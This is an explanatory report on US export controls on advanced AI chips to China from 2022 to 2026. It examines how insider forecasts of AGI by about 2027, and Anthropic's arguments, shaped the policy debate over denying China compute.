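# Short AI timelines in the dispute over AI chip export controls

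## AI chips, export controls and the claim that AGI is near

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and, at times, to much of the rest of the world. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend, are processors for training and running AI models. The restrictions are export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad without a government license. Much of the dispute over these controls depends on forecasts of how soon AI will match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, a level known in the field as artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

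Two camps agree that time is short but draw opposite conclusions about chip exports. One believes that AGI is a few years off, that whoever builds it first may keep the advantage, and that the United States must therefore keep advanced chips out of China now (the denial argument). The other wants American companies to sell chips widely and soon, before Chinese suppliers can fill the orders, so that other countries come to depend on American technology (the lock-in argument). A third group doesn't think AGI is near, so it sees little reason to give up the Chinese market.

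In practice, people mix these positions. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note from Rhodium Group, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds place the AI company Anthropic among those who want tighter controls and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who don't. Huang plays down any coming leap in AI and wants to keep China dependent on American computing power, which is roughly the lock-in argument without the AGI deadline.

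The timing of AI advances affects the case for export controls because China is building its own chip industry. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that if large advances come soon, controls could stop China from deploying advanced AI at scale. If the advances take much longer, China will probably have learned to make the chips itself, and American firms will have lost the revenue from selling them there.

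### What the chips do

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying those numbers by others trillions of times. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. Its performance in a data center also depends on how quickly it can exchange results with other chips, over a link called the interconnect, and how quickly its memory can supply numbers. With slow memory, an expensive processor sits idle most of the time, as Gregory Allen explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Manufacturers therefore package the processor with high-bandwidth memory, which makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to an estimate Allen cites.

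Training sets the model's weights. Developers run enormous amounts of data through the model, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for months. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so the interconnect matters a great deal. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000, and reports expert estimates that the figure could reach millions by 2030.

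Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A single answer may occupy a few chips for a few seconds, but a popular service answers millions of people, and a model that works on a task for hours uses far more chip time. Companies in a country that is short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and serve fewer customers with the models they have. The computing power available for training and inference is usually called "compute".

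### Who makes them

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC relies on machines from a few suppliers. ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the other advanced equipment. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the US share of value added in this equipment market at 41 percent, and the European and Japanese shares at 24 percent each. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent, while Huawei had a small but growing share.

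Nvidia's position also rests on CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for its chips. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve many hard programming problems that CUDA already solves for free. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen quotes an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022.

In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips and SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, produces them. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the kind that the leading factories use, so it uses older machines and exposes a layer of the chip several times to draw finer lines. The Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that Huawei also used other design firms as intermediaries to have Ascend chips made at TSMC.

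### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules and issues the licenses. A company needs a license to ship chips above a performance threshold set by BIS to a restricted destination, and BIS judges each application by a stated policy. For years, the policy for advanced chips going to China was a "presumption of denial", which, as Allen points out, made the license requirement a ban in practice. An administration can reopen a trade by changing how it reviews applications, without changing the threshold.

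BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need licenses for a wider range of goods. The list applies only to the firms and subsidiaries named on it, and companies have reorganized to avoid it. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a state-backed consortium. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology.

TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, so American law would do little here if it covered only goods shipped from America. The foreign direct product rule also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, recounts the rule's history in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.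 The Biden administration extended it from one company to a whole country, for certain kinds of chip. Every advanced chip factory needs American tools, so the rule covers any would-be competitor to Nvidia, wherever it is.

BIS's legal authority exceeds its capacity to enforce the controls. It has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on exporters to check their own customers.

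### The controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024

The rule of October 7, 2022 covered chips that had both a speed of at least 300 trillion operations a second and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The interconnect condition focused the rule on chips for large data centers and excluded game consoles. The same package restricted chip design software, the equipment for making advanced chips, and the American components that China would need to build such equipment. Allen reasoned that a ban on chips alone would have shifted Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese rivals, and that the other restrictions were meant to stop those rivals from using that revenue.

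The controls covered only chips that had both high computing power and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed of its chips for China to 400 gigabytes a second, kept their computing power high, and sold them legally as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS answered on October 17, 2023 by dropping the interconnect test. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, worked through the replacement, which has two measures:

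- Total processing performance is operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The old limit of 300 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers corresponds to a score of 4,800.
- Performance density is that score divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. It serves as a rough measure of how modern the chip is.

A data center chip now needed a full license if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A chip scoring 1,600 meets the second test if its logic area is about 270 square millimeters or less. This test was meant to stop buyers from amassing large numbers of smaller modern chips, without restricting obsolete ones.

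The 2023 rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and for the first time BIS considered where a buyer's parent company has its headquarters. In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one for a French cloud company there. A Chinese firm could still rent time on the same chips from a non-Chinese cloud provider, and CSET warned at the time that this remote access was likely to be the next problem. Nvidia designed another chip to fit under the new limits, the H20, which has less processing power but very good memory, making it well suited to running models.

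The third round of controls, on December 2, 2024, mainly targeted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had until then been able to buy from Samsung for its Ascend chips. BIS barred exports to China of all but its older generations, and used the foreign direct product rule to apply the ban to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea as well as Micron of the United States. BIS also added 140 entities to the Entity List and claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one chip made with American tools, which in principle covers nearly all such equipment. Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries got exemptions.

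### What officials believed in 2022

McGuire recalls that the team behind the first rule worked from the theory that the "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that models would keep improving predictably as developers added compute and data. Some of his colleagues were certain of this, while McGuire thought it only a strong possibility, but they all judged that the controls would be worth having either way. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI in the same years, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, that the scaling research of 2020 convinced him that compute was what mattered. But he insists that the chip rules "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." The government justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he thinks that was sufficient. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings quotes, puts more weight on AI, saying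 that the real cause of the controls was the expectation that chips would drive AI progress.

Buchanan and McGuire are recalling their own foresight after events had largely proved them right, which is a reason for some skepticism. Only a little seems warranted, because the rule came out a month before ChatGPT, and Buchanan had already argued in print in 2020 that policymakers should worry about computing power instead of data.

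Neither man reports a year for AGI, though McGuire did expect exponential progress toward systems that think as well as people. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter in January 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell distinguished a bet on scaling from a bet on AGI. The bet on scaling is that more compute makes better AI and that the best chips are essential to it. The bet on AGI is that a self-reinforcing leap is close, so a brief lead could become a lasting one. The case for the 2022 rule depended only on the bet on scaling, so someone who expected steady improvement over twenty years could have supported it.

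### AGI and the words around it

A short timeline is a forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years. Many short timelines rely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which in the extreme case needs no human researchers. Goujon and Reynolds treat this as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code and tune the operation of chips, but models that build their own successors unaided were, in December 2026, "not yet possible but may be nearing". The denial argument depends on the point in that range at which a small lead starts to compound.

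Distillation, by contrast, helps the follower. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. A company with few chips can use it to gain some of what a company with many chips paid to learn, and a threshold on hardware does nothing to prevent this.

People who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive are often predicting different things. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably come during Trump's term, TIME took him to mean technology that can do economically valuable work and make scientific discoveries by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and his forecast for 2027 was about systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The Brookings analysis is about whether superintelligence, which usually means something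 well beyond human ability, is imminent. A reader could accept its doubts and still expect AGI soon in Altman's sense. Official terms have changed too. The press release for the November 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to AI chips as "super intelligence (SI) chips", though they are the same class of hardware BIS had been calling advanced computing items.

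### Policy turns from 2022 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service's chronology runs to September 2025. Its table dates the first restriction on the H20 to May 2025, but one of its footnotes cites an Nvidia filing of April 9. Both McGuire and Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, also give April.

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
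- **October 2023:** BIS replaces the interconnect test, and extends the chip controls to 43 more countries.
- **December 2024:** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the diffusion rule, a licensing system for AI chips worldwide.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20.
- **May 2025:** The administration drops the diffusion rule.
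- **July 2025:** The administration reverses itself on the H20 and adopts a plan to promote exports of American AI technology.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves sales of the H20, and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- **December 2025:** President Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 to China.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves such chips to case-by-case review and caps volumes at half of comparable US shipments, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).
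- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms need licenses wherever they are, as reported in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- **November 2026:** A new rule restricts remote access and adds license requirements for five countries, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

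## Insider essays forecasting AGI by about 2027 and their use in Washington

Two long essays and a newspaper op-ed, published between June 2024 and April 2025, did much to make 2027 a prominent date in the American debate about AI and China. The lead author of each worked at an AI company or had recently left one. All three appeared after the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, so they can't have caused those rules. At most they gave officials reasons to keep the controls, tighten them or extend them to more countries.

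The longest and earliest of these essays is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time the essay appeared.

### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation to 2027

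Aschenbrenner measures progress by the growth of what he calls effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he uses two trends from the research group Epoch AI. The compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly threefold) for a decade and a half, and efficiency had improved at about the same rate.

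Four years at those rates adds 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six. The extra factor of ten seems to come mostly from his belief that companies would increase spending faster than the trend, perhaps by building chip clusters costing more than $100 billion.

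He adds a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which he doesn't try to put on the same scale. It means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason in steps, use a computer, or work on a problem for weeks instead of minutes. He expected this to turn chatbots into something like remote employees.

Aschenbrenner gets from these quantities to AGI by analogy. In his comparison, GPT-2, in 2019, wrote about as well as a preschooler, and GPT-4 performed like a smart high school student. The gap between them was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute plus a good deal of unhobbling. He reasons that a second jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform PhDs, and concludes that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI. This is the weakest step in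 the chapter, because the school grades are impressions rather than measurements like the trends (he calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed"), and the trends don't determine how capable models will be after the next jump.

He also names ways his forecast could be wrong. Developers were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read, and one large crawl of the internet held only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Progress might stall unless someone found a way for models to learn more from less data. In an addendum, he argues that this decade's growth can't last, because the size of the economy will limit spending and chip designers will have made the easy gains. If AGI doesn't arrive within five to ten years, he thinks it could be a long way off. He is therefore betting that AGI will arrive during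 one unusual burst of investment.

### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI in this sense would quickly lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. He estimates that by 2027 the leading companies' chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. With a few hundred top researchers at a leading laboratory, efficiency was improving by half an order of magnitude a year. He thinks the automated workforce could make a decade of that progress, five orders of magnitude, in a year or less.

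The claim is more modest than it sounds, because he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. He gives several reasons why the speedup would be so much smaller than the increase in effort, and considers limited compute the most important. AI researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the chips used by the humans they replaced. He argues that they would waste less compute by catching bugs before a run, predicting results and learning from small experiments.

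Partial automation also limits the speedup, because if AI does 70 percent of a job, the remaining 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's work might be especially hard to automate, and he allows for a delay, with the tenfold acceleration arriving by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He says the most compelling objection he has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury. Bradbury argues that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if more research effort sped up progress that much, they should be contributing more to the leading laboratories' progress than they do.

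### What he concluded about China

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, and that in a fast enough takeoff even a lead of months might be decisive. He calls the existing chip controls "incredibly prescient", but spends most of the chapter arguing that they won't be enough rather than calling for tighter ones.

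He thinks China can make adequate chips. SMIC could already manufacture at 7 nanometers, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he judged Huawei's Ascend 910B only two to three times worse than Nvidia's chips in performance per dollar. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center, so tripling the manufacturing cost would add less than a quarter to the cost of the data center. He calls how many such chips China could produce a "critical open question". He thinks electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

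The remaining American advantage was a lead in methods, which he considered as useful as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He expected Chinese spies to steal these methods, so his most urgent demand was that the laboratories secure their research secrets and model weights within 12 to 24 months. He also wanted the big clusters built in the United States, and forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

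The essay therefore only partly supports the denial argument. It gives a deadline and describes the stakes, but it plays down the chip shortage that the controls are meant to create. Aschenbrenner's second chapter supports the controls more than his chapter on China does, because if experiments limit the speed of automated research, a country with fewer chips would improve its AI more slowly even after stealing the methods. His analysis also predates some of the controls. In a footnote, he wondered why Chinese firms could still buy Western high-bandwidth memory, and BIS stopped most of that trade six months later.

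### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar line of thought as a story told in dated stages. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is another former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he published a forecast that anticipated $100 million training runs and, as he and his co-authors point out on the scenario's website, sweeping export controls on AI chips.

*AI 2027* moves through four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and then artificial superintelligence. Kokotajlo drew them on a whiteboard for the columnist who wrote The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland, a coauthor, defined the superhuman coder on Lawfare's podcast as a system as good as the best human programmer, but much faster and cheaper. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027. By the middle of that year, a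 fictional American company, OpenBrain, has automated most of its research and is progressing ten times as fast, according to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year, during an arms race with China.

The authors were less confident in the dates than the format suggests. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had given up some plausibility for detail. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an online assessment of the scenario, Kokotajlo saw about a 50 percent chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman coder, and he had revised his median by mid-2025. The reviewer in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* thought the assumptions behind the March date were too aggressive, partly because benchmarks may not capture everything a software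 engineer does, but he expected his disagreement with the authors to be fairly small.

### The op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger

Unlike the two essays, the op-ed is mainly about chip policy. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, combined an AI company chief executive's forecast with a China hawk's policy program. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration and chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

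The essays forecast that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to finish tasks that take people months or years. They argue that the countries that build it first will gain a strategic advantage. Because "AI gains will likely compound on one another", they expect whoever advances most in the next four years to be much stronger for decades. They also say that China was short of good chips but was getting around the export controls through shell companies and data centers abroad.

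Amodei and Pottinger wanted the government to track AI chips, to keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest allies, and to let riskier countries buy American chips only if they promised not to help China and their data centers met security standards. They answered the objection that buyers would turn to Huawei by saying that its chips were substantially worse and that they knew of no noteworthy cluster of Huawei chips outside China.

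The case for urgency depends on the claim that a lead will "compound". If a lead doesn't grow by itself, the next four years are no more critical than the four after them.

### What the documents show about uptake

A week after the op-ed, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which also set security conditions for data centers in third countries. The rule closely resembles the op-ed's proposals, but officials can't have drafted a worldwide licensing system in a week. Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter, quoted the op-ed as a good statement of the belief behind the rule, alongside an anonymous official's remark to the Financial Times that American models were six to 18 months ahead "and so every minute counts". The remark shows that the official agreed with Amodei and Pottinger about urgency, but not that either of them persuaded him.

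In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The commissioners asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a defense rating that would give the project priority access to supplies.

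This looks much like the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted five months earlier. But the commission named as its sources consultations with experts, open-source research and a February 2024 hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which took place four months before his essay appeared. Some of the experts may have read the essay after the hearing, but that is a guess.

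The commission also offered little argument for the program. The chapter's key findings on AI compare the two countries' chips, cloud services, models and data, and describe China's success as mixed, but none mentions AGI. The recommendation defines AGI both as systems "as good as" people and as systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which are very different targets for a crash program. It covers money and contracts but not chip exports. Two commissioners were still discussing the idea in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). By March 2026 the commission had published a working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), warning that even successful controls on training compute might not stop China from gaining an advantage in industrial AI, because open models need less computing power to deploy and Chinese factories generate the data.

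Ben Buchanan had focused on compute since 2020, before either essay was published. Greg Allen of CSIS offered another explanation for the shift in mood in January 2025, when he told TIME that OpenAI's o3 model was leading many people in Washington and Silicon Valley to expect AGI sooner. A surprising test result from o3 could have influenced officials who had read neither essay.

The firmest evidence of influence is an ordinary filing, Anthropic's (2025) March 2025 response to a White House request for advice on its AI plan, which argued that AI systems would increasingly affect national security. When the plan came out that July, the company said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its response. Anthropic has an interest in that claim, and it added that strict export controls were still a "crucial" next step. So even a company with a documented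 channel to the White House hadn't got what it wanted on chips, the issue the timeline argument was supposed to affect. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, Vice President JD Vance reportedly read *AI 2027*, but his administration went on to approve sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China.

### The dates as they stand in December 2026

The forecasts differ in what they date, and most of the deadlines are still ahead.

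| Forecaster and date | What was to happen, and when | Later revision or hedge | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | None | Met for much written and coding work |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Full automation and tenfold speed perhaps only in 2028 | Open; AI leads about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic |
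| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Superintelligence by the end of the decade | None | Open |
| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | AI likely smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027 | Amodei in 2026: likely if scaling continues "a year or two longer" | Open; not reached when Amodei wrote in 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Kokotajlo: about even odds of none by the end of 2027 | Open, with three months left |
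| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Research ten times as fast by mid-2027, superintelligence by the end of the year | Kokotajlo revised his median by mid-2025 | Open; Anthropic put its own speed-up below twofold in August 2026 |

Amodei's dates have slipped only a little. In January 2025 he expected powerful capabilities "in the next 2-3 years" (quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*), which points to 2027 or the start of 2028. His revised forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* points to 2027 or 2028 if scaling continues, and he also asks for tighter chip controls there.

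In both essays, automated AI research causes all the later developments, so the best check on all these forecasts is how much AI research AI already does. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

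If AI does a fraction *s* of the work instantly and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 26 percent, that is about 1.35 times as fast. The tenfold acceleration in both essays requires *s* to reach 90 percent. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

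Figures for code alone look more dramatic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives Claude's share of the code entering production as more than 80 percent, despite the higher figure in its title. It also reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two sets of numbers are compatible because people still have to review the code, and that review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Aschenbrenner described this drag, in which the part that people still do sets the pace.

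The tenfold acceleration had not begun by August 2026, at least at Anthropic. But a share that rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months could reach 90 percent before the end of 2027, though the remaining work may well be the hardest to hand over. Models are also taking on longer jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had compared a chatbot's effort to a few minutes of human thought. On this evidence, 2027 looks early for a fully automated researcher, and Aschenbrenner's fallback of 2028 looks possible.

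### The laboratories' commercial interests

Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells AI and lobbies for chip controls. The controls raise costs for its Chinese competitors, and forecasts of imminent, world-changing AI make its product look more valuable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Programmable Mutter quotes, argue that industry insiders deserve less trust because of such interests and have a record of saying what suits their business. Aschenbrenner also has a stake in AGI through his investment firm.

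Political critics also allege partisanship. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, notes that Anthropic employs former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, and argues that restricting exports pushed rivals to build their own infrastructure. The hires show a close relationship between the company and the people who ran the earlier policy, but not which side persuaded the other.

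A speaker's motive is a reason to check claims that rest on their word, but it doesn't refute their arguments. Anyone can dispute Aschenbrenner's trend lines, which he took from public data, or look for Huawei clusters outside China. Amodei's confidence about 2027, however, presumably draws in part on models and results that outsiders can't see, so some skepticism is fair. The same skepticism applies to Nvidia, which stood to lose sales from the diffusion rule it attacked. Anthropic's statement that its research is not yet twice as fast deserves more trust than its forecasts, since a company trying to inflate its prospects would have little reason to volunteer it.

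OpenAI's recent conduct shows how much a company's interests can change its position. In March 2025 OpenAI told the administration that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". By June 2026 its proposed federal framework had only one line on strengthening controls, which didn't name China. In October 2026 congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that the company had stopped pressing for limits altogether (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). At the time, China hawks were preparing to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defense bill and had counted on OpenAI's support.

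None of the explanations in Stan's article for OpenAI's change concerns when AGI will arrive. One lobbyist said that OpenAI "got the message" that this was no time to challenge the president. Nvidia had also completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of an Ohio data center that OpenAI will lease. Rivalry with Chinese laboratories can't explain the change, because OpenAI still has those rivals. Anthropic has them too, but it backs several of the chip bills, and in September it quit a major technology trade group that was trying to soften them.

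## The argument that a short time to AGI makes denying China chips urgent

Anthropic has probably made the fullest public case for keeping advanced chips from China. Its statements of January 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 differ in dates and emphasis, but the argument in each comes down to five premises:

1. AGI is only a few years off.
2. Compute is the input that decides who can build AGI and use it widely.
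3. China can't make enough advanced chips of its own in that time.
4. Export controls will reduce China's compute before AGI arrives.
5. Being ahead when AGI arrives brings a lasting advantage, or at least time to make the technology safe.

If all five hold, chips sold to China in the next few years do more harm than chips sold later, and the United States should accept the lost revenue and tighten the controls now.

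On this argument, export controls need to keep China short of chips only until AGI arrives. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was asked about Nvidia's objection that lost American sales only create customers for Huawei. He agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called that span "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest.

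Amodei's confidence in the dates has varied. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, a statement from the same month, says that powerful AI will almost certainly arrive by 2030. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still thought it might be one or two years away, but allowed that it could be "considerably further out".

AGI could also come too soon for tighter controls to help. Controls tightened in November 2026 can do little to stop a Chinese company from training a system in early 2027 on chips it already has. The controls matter most if AGI arrives after they have had time to work and before Chinese chip factories catch up. Some of the effect might come quickly, since Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold.

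### Amodei's case after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason in steps, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model, V3, at about $6 million, which suggested that AI might need far fewer chips than people had assumed. Amodei replied a week later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because developers spend whatever they save on training smarter models. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks. A method twice as efficient gets the same result for $5 million, but the developer still spends $10 million or more and gets a better model.

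Amodei guessed that such improvements were cutting training costs about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which perhaps accounted for another factor of two in training cost, so even an eightfold saving would have fit the trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he estimated at a third to a half of what the major American companies had. Its success was therefore poor evidence that a company could manage without chips.

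Amodei expected that AI smarter than nearly everyone at nearly everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, in what he called a "bipolar" world. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies having it. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten billion dollars' worth, so well-enforced controls could determine which world came about.

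He argued that even with equal AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, backed by its large industrial base. His fears about this bipolar world don't depend on AI improving itself, but his hopes for a lasting American lead in the unipolar world do. Because AI can help build smarter AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable. That is more guarded than his op-ed with Pottinger earlier that month, which called such compounding likely.

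Much depends on the lead becoming durable, because by his own estimate training costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes a million chips to train in 2027 takes 250,000 in 2028 and about 62,000 in 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. A country with a tenth of the compute could train an equally good model about 20 months later (log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years), provided it learns the same methods. American companies will have moved on by then, and running millions of copies of a model takes a great many chips even if training it took few. Still, on these numbers the controls only delay China. The unipolar world lasts only if the leader does something during the delay that a latecomer can't undo, or if the delay keeps growing.

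### The testimony of 2025 and the scenarios of 2026

Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made this case to a Senate subcommittee on December 2 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He expected powerful AI "during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. He named energy, talent and compute as the critical resources, and thought China lagged meaningfully only in compute. China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the United States' total. He therefore called access to chips, and to the tools for making them, the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can restrict that access, but it has little say over how many power stations China builds or how many engineers it trains.

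Chhabra urged the government not to sell China chips like the H200, and later that month President Trump agreed to sell it. Chhabra also thought chipmaking equipment gave the United States its most durable leverage, because buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, while a full set of machines supports production for years. Restricting finished chips is more urgent if AGI is close, though the machines matter more on a longer timeline.

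Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) moves the date slightly, to 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only months. The company attributes this narrow gap to China's talented researchers and to Chinese companies getting around their shortage by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close those routes.

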